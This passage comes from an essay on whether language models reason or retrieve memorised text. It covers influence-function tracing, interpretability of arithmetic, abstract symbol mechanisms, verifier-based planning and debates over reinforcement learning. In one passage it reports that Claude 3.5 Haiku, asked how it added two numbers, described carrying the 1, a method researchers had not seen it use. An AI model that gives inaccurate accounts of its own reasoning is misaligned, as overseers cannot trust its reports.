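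The claim that models need a similar task in the store is true in the weak sense that rare tasks are harder for them, as McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers. But a model can be less accurate on new tasks and still solve most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer planning tasks when random strings replaced the names. Farrell and colleagues' reason also applies best to base models, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for the right answer even if the text that leads there is improbable.

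### What could count against it?

When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, a defender of the storage view can reply that the training data must have contained something similar. Outsiders can't check this for a commercial model. If the defender gives the same reply to every success, no result can count against the view, and we can no longer use it to predict which tasks the next model will fail.

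Kambhampati recognises that reasoning is hard to tell from recall in people too. Interviewers used to ask candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when it was new, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions. To separate reasoning from recall in language models, he renamed the actions in planning problems. GPT-4 then failed almost completely, as would be expected if it relied on approximate retrieval, but o1-preview and later models did much better.

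Chollet also made a testable claim, and he changed his mind after seeing o3's result. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he summarised his earlier view of language models as "memorize, fetch, apply". He held that such a system could reach any level of skill with enough data but couldn't adapt to a new task. Adapting, he argued, requires a stock of reusable programs and the ability to combine them into a new one, and older models had only the programs. He credited o3 with the ability to combine them, and speculated that it searches through possible chains of thought while another model judges how promising they are. In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, he said that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

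Chollet still thought that knowledge limited what models could do. *ARC Prize 2025*, which he co-wrote, says that current systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data cover it well enough and a program can check the results. It adds that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. That contrast seems too strong, since a good chess player or lawyer also reasons much better inside their own field. When Fast Company Middle East asked him why models struggled with the ARC-AGI-3 games, Chollet said they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and so couldn't handle a game unlike any they had played.

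Astra later won nearly all of those games, perhaps helped by practice on similar ones. If "coverage" includes knowing how to explore an unfamiliar game, it includes a general skill, and the disagreement is mostly about how widely that skill applies.

### Tracing answers to documents

A more direct approach is to find out which training documents affect an answer. Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models from the company Cohere with 7 and 35 billion weights. They wanted to know how an answer q would change if a document d had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

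influence of d on q ≈ ∇log p(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

Here ∇log p(d) is the direction in which moving the weights makes the document more probable, and ∇log p(q) is the same for the answer. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. The influence is large and positive if learning the document also pushes the model towards the answer. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the researchers had to approximate it.

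"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked five million training documents by their influence on models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type, and they often showed how to solve such a problem with a formula or code.

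To find the slope of the line through (2, 5) and (6, 17), a model has to calculate (17 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 3. A page of code that calculates slopes for other points can help with this question and with any other pair of points, whereas a page about Dante's birthplace helps with very few questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason in a way that is unlike retrieval and closer to a general strategy built from worked procedures. Their conclusion is the most direct published reply to Kambhampati's account, and it fits Chollet's idea of a stock of programs much better than the idea of a stock of answers.

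The study covered only five million documents, a small sample of the training data, so the answers could have appeared in documents outside it. Its estimates of influence are rough, and calculating a slope is a familiar school problem. The results show that a model can learn a method from examples and apply it to new numbers, but not what it does when no document contains a suitable method.

### Narrow rules and abstract symbols

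Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how several models, including Llama 3, do short sums internally. They changed the activity of parts of the network to find out which parts the answer depended on, then studied individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Most of the important neurons followed narrow rules. For example, a neuron might become active when a number falls within a certain range and make a group of possible answers more likely.

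A model can add two numbers by combining rules that each only narrow down the answer. In an invented example, one neuron raises the scores of results from 80 to 89 for 47 + 38, while another raises the scores of results that end in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of such rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", explained most of the models' accuracy. They found no sign of the method that children learn at school.

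This supports part of the storage view, because each rule covers only some sums and together they may not work for longer numbers. But the rules are not stored sums, because a neuron that responds to the size of a result and another that responds to its last digit can contribute to many sums the model has never seen. Arithmetic without a chain of thought is also an unfavourable case, since a person who had to answer at once might use similar shortcuts.

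Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar split in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the result while another worked out that it ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, which the researchers had not seen it do. The part of the model that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in quite different text, where the model had to add such numbers without being asked to.

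The same researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represented "Texas" internally and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". So it combined two facts it had learned in training instead of recalling one sentence that contained both. The researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't assume that the model handles the rest the same way.

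Yang and colleagues (2025) found the strongest evidence of a general mechanism, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Taylor Webb, who had defended the models in the dispute over letter strings, is one of the authors. They gave Llama 3.1 70B sequences of arbitrary words that follow a pattern such as A B A. After "lamp river lamp" and "cup stone cup", the continuation of "door grass" is "door". Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

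1. Heads in the early layers give each word a label for its role in the pattern, such as "first item".
2. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the current example and copy it.

The middle step predicts roles, so it can work for words that have never occurred together. To test whether the heads caused the answers, the researchers copied the heads' activity between prompts in which the words had different roles or followed different patterns. The answers changed as they should if the explanation is correct. The researchers also found similar mechanisms in other families of models, though less clearly in some.

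The induction heads that Song and colleagues studied match a token to an earlier copy of itself, whereas these heads match tokens that play the same role. Matching by role is closer to what people mean by reasoning with a rule. A B A is a very simple pattern, and a model that can represent it may lack the mechanisms for harder ones. But these heads are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model only blends stored text. A single model may well use narrow rules for short sums and abstract roles for patterns.

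### Who checks the answer?

Kambhampati thinks language models can still help with planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose that a model should suggest plans and a separate program should check them. If the program finds a fault, it reports the fault to the model, which tries again. The final plan is correct because the program accepts only valid plans.

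Kambhampati objects to having the model check its own plans. In two of his group's studies, this made the results worse, because the models accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. He also warns against having a person prompt the model repeatedly until it succeeds, because the person may know the answer and steer the model towards it without meaning to. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people.

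Later evidence partly supports him on self-checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, reasoning training made models much better at solving problems but also more likely to accept wrong solutions. The trained models gained less from checking their own work but became more useful for checking the work of models from other families. This is probably because a model is more likely to accept the kind of mistake it makes itself.

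But needing a checker to guarantee that a plan is correct doesn't mean a model can't plan. Without an outside checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks than the classical planners did. People can't guarantee that their plans are correct either, which is why engineers and mathematicians have others review their work.

An outside checker, the Lean program, did check Astra's proofs of open conjectures, much as Kambhampati recommends. No person guided the attempts, so the Clever Hans objection doesn't apply. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but something still has to produce a correct one. Checking random sequences of steps would take far too long, as Gowers's argument implies, so the model must have narrowed the search a great deal. Kambhampati calls this "idea generation", which is most of what a mathematician does.

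### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reasoning models are the main difficulty for the storage view, so it matters where their abilities come from. Developers usually train them by rewarding answers that a program can check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

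Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In practice, they make n attempts, count the number c that succeed, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. They then average the result over all problems.

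Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each of them 2% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model reaches 99.4% and the trained model only 50%. Training has made the model more reliable, but it can no longer solve a problem that it used to solve occasionally.

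In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), across several model families, sizes and training methods. The trained versions solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models and that training narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve. In their tests, training on a stronger model's answers could add new patterns of reasoning.

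Large values of k can be misleading, because a model may guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues used problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. The researchers read some of the solutions to check for guessing, and they also used programming problems, where guessing hardly ever works. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained models kept an advantage even at large k.

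NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) reports that training a small model for longer with reinforcement learning, on a wide range of tasks, let it solve problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so it wasn't a true base model. Yuan and colleagues' results with combined functions also suggest that reinforcement learning can teach more than reliability, at least when a model has already learned the individual functions.

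*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, so a problem the model never solves provides no successful attempt to learn from. If the chance of success is one in 10,000 and the model makes 16 attempts, all of them will fail more than 99.8% of the time. The problems the model could learn most from therefore contribute almost nothing to its training. The paper accepts that standard RLVR often fails to extend the range of problems a model can solve, but argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can extend it.

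By mid-2026, the dispute was largely about which kinds of training extend a model's range. Yue and colleagues' finding is good evidence about the standard training method on the models they tested, but weaker evidence about the leading models, whose developers use undisclosed methods and far more computing power. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for a model such as Astra because they have no access to its base model.

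Even if Yue and colleagues are completely right, that would not show that language models are stores of knowledge. A solution that a base model finds once in 256 attempts is within its abilities, but the model may have worked it out without having seen it in the training text. There is also no sharp line between making a rare solution common and creating a new one. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including every short proof that nobody has found yet. If training raises the probability of such a proof from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in ten, it would be odd to say that the base model already had the ability to find it.

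### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly for caution because the models' abilities are uneven. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she observes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, whereas a model can do advanced mathematics and then fail at a school problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. A paper co-written by Ethan Mollick had described a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023.

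Mitchell argues that benchmarks hide this unevenness. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. A system can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. One network that classified skin lesions learned to associate rulers with cancer, because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She also finds the comparison with libraries useful, because people who think of a model as a kind of person are more likely to give it tests designed for people, such as IQ tests.

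Her criticism of benchmarks is sound, and the altered riddles show that some fairly recent models still have the problem. But several of her examples, including the kiwi problem, come from much older systems. Uneven ability also has several possible causes. A model can fail on an easy task because it lacks relevant data, misreads the input, loses its notes or follows a habit that the wording triggers.

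The forum post *what if llms are mostly crystallized intelligence* proposes a more modest storage view. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The post rejects the idea that models are mere parrots and treats the two kinds of intelligence as continuous. It suggests that models have much less fluid intelligence than people who do equally well on familiar tasks, and that their progress may depend mainly on relevant training data. If so, companies would have to collect data field by field, and models' abilities would stay uneven.

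This version has the advantage of being testable. It predicts that a model will be strongest where relevant data is most plentiful, and that training in one field will help only a little in others. The sharp difference between some models' scores on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and on the games fits this prediction. The results on obscure programming languages fit it less well, since GPT-5.4 mastered Whitespace once it had tools, without any new training data.
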